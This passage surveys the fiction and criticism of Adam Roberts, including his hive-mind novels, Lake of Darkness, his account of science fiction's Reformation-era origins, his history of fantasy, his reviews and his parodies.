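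Roberts doesn't share the belief Jacobs's machine would be reporting. In the acknowledgements he calls himself "an atheist writing a novel about why you should believe in God".

### *New Model Army* and *The This*

*New Model Army* takes its title from Parliament's army in the English Civil War. Roberts's version is a mercenary force in a near-future British civil war. Its soldiers are good with computers, and five thousand of them link their minds into a kind of wiki, which lets them reach the right combat decision together and at once and so outthink conventional armies. The joint force is called Pantegral, after the giants in Rabelais.

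Clute, who liked this novel less than Roberts did, found the way the minds join obscure and the suggestion that the army is itself a giant creature "perilously abstract". The second complaint is more serious. Five thousand people can make better decisions together than any of them would alone without becoming a new person, just as a wiki's editors can produce a good article without the wiki being a person. For Pantegral to be a giant and not just a well-run army, it needs thoughts or wishes that don't belong to any of its soldiers.

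Nobody in Pantegral owns the others, as Petja wanted to in *Salt*, so the arrangement looks fairer, but it might still take as much away from each soldier.

In *The This*, the joining spreads from an army to the whole species. An app gives its users communication so intense that it is close to telepathy, and turns humanity into a kind of hive mind, in which many individuals think or act as one. Clute writes that the process "enables or enforces" this communication. The difference between the two verbs matters because someone who joins to talk more easily with friends has not necessarily agreed to stop being a separate person, and after the merger it may be unclear who is left to object.

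Roberts takes the idea beyond technology. In his blog post *topological theology*, Jacobs connects *The This* with G. W. F. Hegel, who saw history as the process by which mind comes to understand itself as a single whole, the Absolute. One of the novel's names for the Absolute is "Abby". According to the *Strange Horizons* review, a being from outside our dimensions engineers space and time, and manipulates the events of the story, to help bring about a universe that is conscious of itself. For a Hegelian, the hive mind could be a step towards something better than separate people. But if this being has arranged the outcome in advance, it is harder to believe that the users chose it. *Bête* shows more clearly what joining does to one individual, because Roberts follows a single man up to the moment when he lets another mind into his head.

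### *Lake of Darkness*

*Lake of Darkness* (2024) takes place a few thousand years from now, when families of AIs support a peaceful human civilisation across the galaxy. Nobody has to work, but most people choose to. Anyone who dislikes one society can move to another or start a new one. Plough's *Book Tour* (2024) explains that faster-than-light travel has made war impractical, because no general can plan an attack when effects no longer follow their causes. People pursue their interests in "fandoms", so a leading scientist is an esteemed member of physics fandom.

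Few adults can read or write, because an AI will tell them whatever they want to know. Roberts jokes about this by having his characters pilot "startships" and sing "We all live in a yellow sunny scene". Jacobs realised from such mistakes that these people know very little, and compared them with the coddled passengers in the film *WALL-E*.

In his summary for Creative Writing at Leicester, *Adam Roberts, "Lake of Darkness"* (2025), Roberts writes that an expedition to a black hole "discovers, or seems to," that something lives inside it. A crewman called Raine says he has been contacted by a being known as the Gentleman, who is the devil or somebody very like him. Raine murders all his crewmates, and evil spreads through the utopias like an infection. A historian, Saccade, interviews Raine in virtual reality and comes out wanting to kill. A second expedition goes after her, and its crew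 split into factions. The Gentleman, wearing a mauve jacket and carrying a walking stick, appears to one of them, a lonely physicist named Joyns. When she tells him he isn't there, he replies that "here" is a more complicated idea than she thinks.

He tells Joyns that she lives in a "hobbytopia". He argues that work made human beings what they are, and that without it they have gone back to infancy, with machines looking after them as adults once looked after toddlers. He says they have no Homer or Shakespeare of their own. He tells her that there would be suffering if she let him out, but that nothing great is possible without it.

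Several critics thought the Gentleman was largely right about the people. Deighton (2025), in *Lake of Darkness by Adam Roberts*, wrote that leaving translation to AIs and work to machines makes the typical human infantile to a degree. SFCrowsnest's *Lake Of Darkness by Adam Roberts (book review)* also describes the people as childlike and rather shallow. Di Filippo (2024), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Lake of Darkness by Adam Roberts*, saw the novel as a commentary on progressive SF, especially Le Guin's, and thought the slaughter on the second expedition tended to support the Gentleman's criticism.

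Walton (2025), in *Lake of Darkness x Nexus of Joy*, thought such readers had fallen for the Gentleman's argument. He doesn't bother to finish it, trailing off into "something something cuckoo-clocks", a nod to Orson Welles's speech in *The Third Man* about how bloodshed in Italy produced the Renaissance while peace in Switzerland produced the cuckoo clock. Walton argues that the case for toil is so familiar that the devil hardly needs to make it, and that readers now take almost any utopia for a warning. The reviewer for Plough agreed that anyone who mostly sides with Satan has "lost the plot", but admitted that Satan builds his great lie out of many small truths.

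Walton and Plough make the stronger argument about suffering. The killings can't show that a life of ease leads to disaster, because the Gentleman sets them off himself, and these people do in fact work. The Gentleman's charge that they are childish is harder to dismiss, since Roberts supports it independently with the garbled songs and titles. Power describes Roberts's earlier novel *Stone* as a scathing study of the recklessness of a galactic utopia with nothing to worry about, and says he keeps returning to the idea. The AIs in *Lake of Darkness* have left people free to do anything, and people have forgotten how to read. A reader can consider this a real loss and still not want the devil released.

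### "Lad and the Devil"

Roberts again paired a devil with a computer in *Lad and the Devil*, a story he published in his newsletter on 11 September 2026 (Roberts, 2026). A woman called Sheri Hazard finds herself in a dark fairy-tale wood, where the trees are data storage, with a computer in the form of a tall, elegant man. Mocking humans named him Count Peter because it sounds like "computer". He asks her to tell him a story and listens with his eyes shut.

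In Sheri's story, a man named Lad needs a bridge to reach his wife, and the Devil helps him build it in return for the first soul to cross. Lad tries to cheat by throwing a bone so that his dog runs over first. The Devil refuses the dog because dogs have no souls, a view Graham Penhaligon would have shared. The bridge collapses at sunrise with Lad and his wife on it, and Sheri leaves the Count to decide whether they went to hell or to a new and brighter land.

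### Roberts on machine writing

On 11 November 2023 the *Guardian* published *'It is a beast that needs to be tamed'*, a collection in which twelve novelists and poets, including Bernardine Evaristo, Jeanette Winterson and Roberts, considered what AI might do to fiction. The blog Turn and Work quotes two of the other contributors. Nick Harkaway asked why we would build tools to do things that people enjoy and are already good at, and YZ Chin worried that readers who ordered stories to their exact taste would never find anything else to like.

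Roberts said that he listens to music while drafting to distract his "inner censor", the self-conscious part of his mind that would otherwise interrupt him. He leaves the conscious work of revising and correcting until afterwards. He said that his first drafts quite often surprise him. People who ask a machine for a story may also be surprised by what they get, but Roberts writes the sentences himself before he judges them.

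Later comments by Roberts on machine writing are hard to find, so this is evidence of what he thought in late 2023 and may not be his opinion now. Two years later, the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reported that 51% of the published novelists in a British survey thought AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely.

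## Literary histories, reviews and parodies

Roberts's best-known idea as a critic is that science fiction began around 1600, as an offshoot of the Protestant Reformation. In the second edition of *The History of Science Fiction*, Roberts (2016) recalls that he had expected to begin in the early nineteenth century, as most historians of the genre do, but changed his mind after finding so much obvious SF from the two centuries before.

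### The argument for 1600

Roberts declines to define SF in a sentence, but he reviews other critics' attempts, including Darko Suvin's. Suvin thinks SF depends on estrangement, meaning that the writer builds another world around some new thing, such as a time machine, so that readers see their own world afresh. Roberts's working definition covers stories about travel through space, travel through time and imaginary technology. It also includes utopias, because their authors extrapolate from social theory much as other SF writers do from machines.

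Roberts treats space travel as "the trunk" of science fiction and the rest as branches. An ancient Greek could hire a ship to Sicily, and could in theory have sailed as far as America, but no ship would take him to the Moon. So when Antonius Diogenes sent his characters there, he was writing a new kind of traveller's tale. In Roberts's account, stories about technology grew out of voyage stories because long journeys need a lot of equipment. An early example is a 1632 novel by Charles Sorel, which includes an android woman fluent in every language. Time travel stories arrived only in the late nineteenth century, when scientists were starting to connect time with space. Stories about the future therefore come late in this history, and John Clute observes in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction that the future interests Roberts less than space does.

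Roberts finds a gap of more than a thousand years in science fiction after the Greeks. In his account, the genre resumes with Johannes Kepler's *Somnium* (1634), Francis Godwin's *The Man in the Moone* (1638) and Cyrano de Bergerac's lunar voyage of 1657, and continues without a break from then on. Roberts explains both the gap and its end by religion. In 1600 the Inquisition in Rome burned Giordano Bruno, who had taught that the universe is infinite and contains innumerable worlds.

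Roberts borrows from the critic William Empson an explanation of why the idea of other inhabited worlds was so dangerous. The Church taught that Christ died once, on Earth, to save humanity. If there are people on Mars, then either God has unjustly left them without salvation, or Christ was crucified there and on every other inhabited planet too, and his death on Earth is no longer unique. Dante could put inhabitants on the planets without offending anyone because his heavens were a sort of extension of the Earth. Teika Marija Smits, reviewing the second edition for *Shoreline of Infinity*, lists Bruno's religious and philosophical views alongside his astronomy as reasons for his execution, which makes the execution a less clear symbol than Roberts needs.

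Thinkers in Protestant countries had somewhat more freedom to speculate, and their early writing about space travel included theology. Godwin's hero says "Jesus Maria" to the people he meets on the Moon, and at the word "Jesus" they all fall to their knees. John Wilkins, writing about the Moon in the same year, worried whether its inhabitants were descended from Adam and how they could be saved.

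In the last step of his argument, Roberts traces two kinds of fantastic story to two beliefs about communion. Catholics believe the bread really becomes the body of Christ, and the Protestants he has in mind believe it only stands for Christ. He thinks Catholic imaginations kept the magic, in a tradition that leads to Tolkien, while Protestant imaginations gave the work of magic to machines, which led to SF. Roberts says fantasy always has a priest, since a wizard is a kind of priest, and that in SF a piece of technology usually takes the priest's place.

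Roberts thinks most good SF contains both the Catholic and the Protestant outlook, whatever the author's religion, and that the argument between them made the genre. In Gene Wolfe's *Long Sun* novels (1993–96), a priest called Silk lives on an enormous spaceship whose passengers have forgotten it is one. His gods appear on screens and turn out to be the stored personalities of long-dead people, some of them mad. Roberts calls this a Protestant plot. But Wolfe, a Catholic, also gives Silk a vision from a being called the Outsider, who has no technological explanation.

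Roberts's other good example is James Blish's *A Case of Conscience* (1958), about a Jesuit who decides that the sinless aliens of the planet Lithia are the devil's work. He exorcises the planet just as human mining sets off a chain reaction that destroys it. Roberts says that a Catholic may find an interesting theological problem in the story, while other readers find something close to a celebration of genocide.

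### Rival dates and objections

The novelist Brian Aldiss dated SF from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). As Roberts reports the argument, most people had no general idea of science until the nineteenth century, so nobody could have written science fiction earlier. The novelist and critic Samuel Delany saw little reason to go back much further than 1926, when the American magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback named the genre. Delany thinks of SF as a way of reading. In a realist novel "her world exploded" is a metaphor, but in SF it may mean that a planet blew up. Kepler and Cyrano knew nothing of such conventions and would not be able to follow a modern SF story.

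Roberts replies that the Greek sculptor Phidias would probably be baffled by Henry Moore, but both men were sculptors. This addresses the point about bafflement but doesn't quite address Delany's argument, because if SF is a set of reading habits, it began when readers acquired them, whatever the older books look like. Roberts's case about Gernsback is stronger. He says that American dominance of the genre began in the 1920s, not the genre itself. French writers had led it from the seventeenth century into the nineteenth, so Jules Verne comes nearer the end of a tradition than the beginning.

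He also suspects that critics choose late dates because they don't enjoy the early books, and he can't blame anyone for avoiding the "tedium" of interplanetary voyages in Latin. This is unfair to Aldiss, who had a proper reason. Roberts answers him better elsewhere in the book, arguing that the division between arts and sciences is itself Victorian. The word "scientist" was proposed in the early 1830s by analogy with "artist". A historian who dates science fiction from the arrival of science in the nineteenth-century sense is therefore starting only when people had begun to think of science as the opposite of art.

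French writers are also a problem for Roberts's argument, because France was mostly Catholic. He makes an exception for sceptical Catholics such as Descartes and Voltaire. But if that exception has to cover most of the writers from the country that led the genre for two centuries, the Reformation explains less than he claims.

Dan Hartland, who reviewed the first edition for *Strange Horizons*, was glad that Roberts took films, television and comics seriously and refused to treat SF as a twentieth-century invention. He was not convinced by the conclusions. Hartland wrote that Roberts states the division between Protestant and Catholic strongly in his preface and then spends the rest of the book qualifying it: "The back-pedaling is furious." A reviewer quoted by the novelist Jeff VanderMeer in *New Adam Roberts Book on SF/F?* (2008) had the same complaint, that governing concepts "can become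 prisons". Roberts can answer that his thesis was always about the argument between the two sides, but then both magic and machinery count as evidence for it, and it is hard to think of an SF novel that would count against it.

Hartland also objected that Roberts describes moon voyages, utopias, invasion stories and tales of the last man on Earth without proving that the people writing one kind had learned from the others. He asked whether Kepler was building on Lucian, the second-century Greek satirist who wrote about a ship travelling to the Moon, but Kepler says in his notes to *Somnium* that he had read Lucian's voyage while learning Greek. Hartland's stronger example is George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), about a German invasion of England. He doubted that Chesney had any interest in moon voyages when he wrote it.

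Patrick Parrinder (2009) was more generous in a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, although Roberts lists him among the critics who start with Verne and Wells. He called the framework "distinctly controversial" but "none the worse for that", and complained mainly about omissions, including Mark Twain, Kurt Vonnegut and Doris Lessing. He also objected that Roberts passed quickly over the years from 400 to 1600 without mentioning the mathematics, science and medicine of the world outside Europe, or asking whether Arabic, Chinese, Indian or Persian literature had any bearing on SF. Parrinder noted too that Roberts called Kafka's *The Trial* "obviously SF" without saying why.

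For the second edition Roberts rewrote large parts of the book and expanded his few pages on the Middle Ages into a chapter. He thanked Clute for a "rigorously critical" review of the first. He drew on the philosopher Charles Taylor for a subtler account of the Reformation, and pointed out that it happened at different speeds in different places and didn't happen at all in much of the world, but he kept his date. He admitted that the argument had persuaded few scholars and that this might be "because it is wrong", though he still considered it "both original and true". Smits found his reasoning difficult to argue with, but expected people to contest it because seventeenth-century science looks so little like ours.

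Roberts's argument is strongest for the early books, because Godwin and Wilkins plainly worried about salvation on the Moon. It is weaker for modern SF, which he says keeps returning to saviours and a sense of wonder because it came out of the quarrel of the Reformation. Writers in any country with a Christian past might be drawn to saviours, whether or not that country had a Reformation.

### *Fantasy: A Short History* and three other studies

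Roberts wrote in 2016 that fantasy also descended from the Reformation, but that this was an argument for a different book. *Fantasy: A Short History* (2025) largely makes that argument. It seems at first to contradict *The History of Science Fiction*, in which SF splits off from an older tradition of magical stories, because Roberts now calls fantasy "the more recent phenomenon".

In an interview at Oxford, Roberts (2025) distinguished "fantastica", meaning any story containing things impossible in our world, from fantasy as a genre with its own shelves in bookshops. Fantastica is very old, while the fantasy genre grew mostly out of Tolkien and C. S. Lewis, whose books came out in the 1950s and became huge bestsellers in the 1960s. The genre also had roots in Lewis Carroll, William Morris and, further back, John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, a religious allegory that is also a quest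 through a vividly described imaginary country.

Stephanie Burt, who teaches English at Harvard, gives the fullest account of the argument in her *Strange Horizons* review. As she describes it, fantasy readers want to go back to an enchanted past, which nobody can want until science, capitalism and Protestantism have taken the enchantment away. Roberts thinks this limits the genre's politics. Magic and myth aren't rational, so fantasy "can never really be liberal". He prefers writers who see that the warrior societies they describe would not work. He says George R. R. Martin's audience have "their chivalric cake and eat it too".

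Burt also picks out Roberts's close reading of a name in Ursula K. Le Guin's Earthsea books. In the books' magical language, *tolk* means stone and *inien* means sea. Combined as the name of Le Guin's world, they make "tolk-inien", which Roberts takes as her tribute to Tolkien.

Burt enjoyed the prose but thought the book had fewer surprises than the history of SF. She noticed that it was mostly about England, much as Parrinder had called the earlier book Anglocentric, and regretted the absence of comics. Alan Jacobs called it "an outstanding survey" and was amazed by how many fantasy novels Roberts had read. He particularly admired the idea that fantasy is a displaced vision of Catholicism as a Protestant culture sees it, a return to Roberts's argument of 2006. The science writer Brian Clegg (2025) gave the book five stars on his blog but complained about the critical terminology and some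 unexplained Latin. Roberts, who had read very widely in the genre to write it, told his Oxford interviewer that he was taking a bit of a break from fantasy.

His other studies since 2010 are narrower. In *The Riddles of the Hobbit* (2013), he starts from the riddle contest between Bilbo and Gollum, connects it with the riddles of Old English poetry, and treats Tolkien's novel as a kind of riddle. *H G Wells: A Literary Life* (2019) grew out of a blog about his reading of Wells's very large output, including the many books that hardly anyone now reads. *It's the End of the World* (2020), written for general readers, is about the ways people have imagined the world ending, from divine judgement to zombies and plague, and the fears behind these ideas.

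### Reviews and the newsletter

Roberts first published much of his criticism free online. He wrote for The Valve, a group blog with a regular audience of 30,000 to 40,000, according to Royal Holloway. Jacobs wrote in The New Atlantis that he got to know Roberts in its comments section. By 2010 Roberts was reviewing Robert Jordan's fantasy series *The Wheel of Time* on his own blog, Punkadiddle. A later blog, Sibilant Fricative, was still active in December 2023. He also reviews SF for the *Guardian*. *Strange Horizons* lists reviews by him up to April 2025, including reviews of an epic poem about the apocalypse, the fourth *Transformers* film and Tolkien's translation of *Beowulf*.

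He collected some of these pieces in *Sibilant Fricative* (2014) and *Rave and Let Die* (2015), which covers the SF and fantasy of 2014. Clute calls the contents of both books "enjoyably gonzo".

In his review of the film *Wonka*, posted on Christmas Day 2023, Roberts follows his habit of taking what is on the screen literally and working out what would have to be true, which is also roughly how he writes novels. Here he does it to show that the filmmakers hadn't thought about it. Willy Wonka's mother has an Irish accent and Willy has an American one. Since she brought him up on a boat, Roberts concludes that she must have put on an American accent throughout his childhood, and wonders why anyone would go to the trouble. He also points out that everyone in the audience knows at once that her secret ingredient for chocolate will be love, while Willy fails to guess.

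He now publishes mostly in a Substack newsletter named Substack-ships On Fire, Off The Shoulder Of Orion, after the dying android's speech in *Blade Runner*. He has posted stories there (including "Lad and the Devil"), news of *Frankenstein Rex*, and essays unrelated to SF. In an essay on a William Blake engraving, Roberts (2025) considers the legend that Joseph of Arimathea came to England, which he doesn't believe at all. He traces Blake's figure of Joseph to a bystander in a Michelangelo fresco that Blake knew only from a copy.

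On 4 September 2026 Roberts reviewed Philip Hensher's *A History of the Novel in Britain*, which covers the years from 1700 to 2000. *Prospect*'s reviewer had thought Hensher an excellent choice to write it. Roberts (2026) grants that the book is fluent and doesn't turn into a string of plot summaries, but he disputes its starting point. Hensher says the novel began around 1700 because most novelists have thought so, and that Anthony Trollope knew he wasn't writing the same sort of thing as an Elizabethan romance. Hensher adds that it would be unwise to correct Trollope. Roberts replies that he is a novelist too, and objects that Trollope's definition of a novel, as a picture of common life with humour and pathos, would exclude most of what Roberts thinks matters in fiction.

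This repeats his disagreement with Delany. In both cases a critic dates the start of a form to when it began to look like the kind the critic knows, and Roberts objects that forms change.

He also tests Hensher's rules against Hensher's own choices. Hensher excludes *Treasure Island* because it is for children, but includes *Alice*. He praises Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* for being good enough to escape its genre, which Roberts calls "a backhanded sort of compliment". He leaves out *Pilgrim's Progress*, *Watership Down* and all utopias. Hensher calls Tolkien's style frightful and Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express* the most stupid novel he read for the book. Roberts complains that Hensher never asks why so many people like these writers, though he doesn't insist that Hensher should like them himself. Roberts can reasonably ask this of another historian because, according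 to Burt, he asks the same question in *Fantasy* about novels he can't stand.

### Parodies and homages

Roberts's parodies are the least academic books he has written. The first six appeared within about three years, when the *Lord of the Rings*, *Matrix* and *Star Wars* films were recent or still coming out.

| Parody | Target | Name on the cover |
|---|---|---|
| *The Soddit* | *The Hobbit* | A. R. R. R. Roberts |
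| *The Sellamillion* | *The Silmarillion* | A. R. R. R. Roberts |
| *The McAtrix Derided* | *The Matrix* | The Robertski Brothers |
| *Star Warped* | *Star Wars* | A. R. R. R. Roberts |
| *The Va Dinci Cod* | Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* | Don Brine |
| *Doctor Whom* | *Doctor Who* | A. R. R. R. Roberts |
| *I Am Scrooge* | *A Christmas Carol*, with zombies | Adam Roberts |
| *The Dragon with the Girl Tattoo* | Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* | Adam Roberts |
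| *I, Soddit* | *The Hobbit* again | A. R. R. R. Roberts |

The jokes are broad. Brown's heroes look for the Holy Grail, which Brine replaces with a cod. *Doctor Whom*, subtitled *ET Shoots and Leaves*, also parodies Lynne Truss's bestselling punctuation guide, *Eats, Shoots & Leaves*.

The title of *The Soddit* already shows Roberts's method of parody. Tolkien's full title is *The Hobbit, or There and Back Again*, an old-fashioned double title that also promises a safe return. Roberts keeps the "or" but writes a much longer subtitle, which admits that the book is an attempt to cash in, repeats variations on "there and back again", and ends "It Was by the Front Door All Along". This exaggerates Tolkien's cosiness by making a journey to a dragon's mountain sound like a search for something mislaid at home.

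In his homages, Roberts takes an older writer's idea and develops it further. He has said that writing is like reading "but more so", a remark Stephen Dougherty (2017) quotes from the preface to a volume of essays on Roberts. *Splinter* (2007) reworks Verne's *Hector Servadac*, in which a comet carries off a piece of the Earth with people on it. The publisher sold the novel in a box with Roberts's translation of Verne, so that readers could compare the two.

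In *Swiftly* (2008), Roberts imagines that the peoples in *Gulliver's Travels* were real and survived into the nineteenth century. The British have enslaved the tiny Lilliputians, and in 1848 Britain itself is invaded. Swift made his courtiers six inches tall to show how petty they looked, whereas Roberts asks what an industrial country would do with workers that small. His question is much more about Britain than about making fun of Swift.

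*Twenty Trillion Leagues under the Sea* (2014) is the closest to the border between parody and serious fiction. Clute thinks its title hints at another spoof, and the submarine's name, the *Plongeur*, is a joke, since the word can mean "dishwasher" as well as "diver". But he says that Roberts tells the story "with almost unsmiling intensity". In 1958 France's first nuclear submarine begins to sink on its trial voyage and keeps sinking, far past the depth where the sea should end. Verne's twenty thousand leagues were the distance travelled through the ocean, whereas Roberts sends his crew straight down, into other dimensions and towards something that may be a god.
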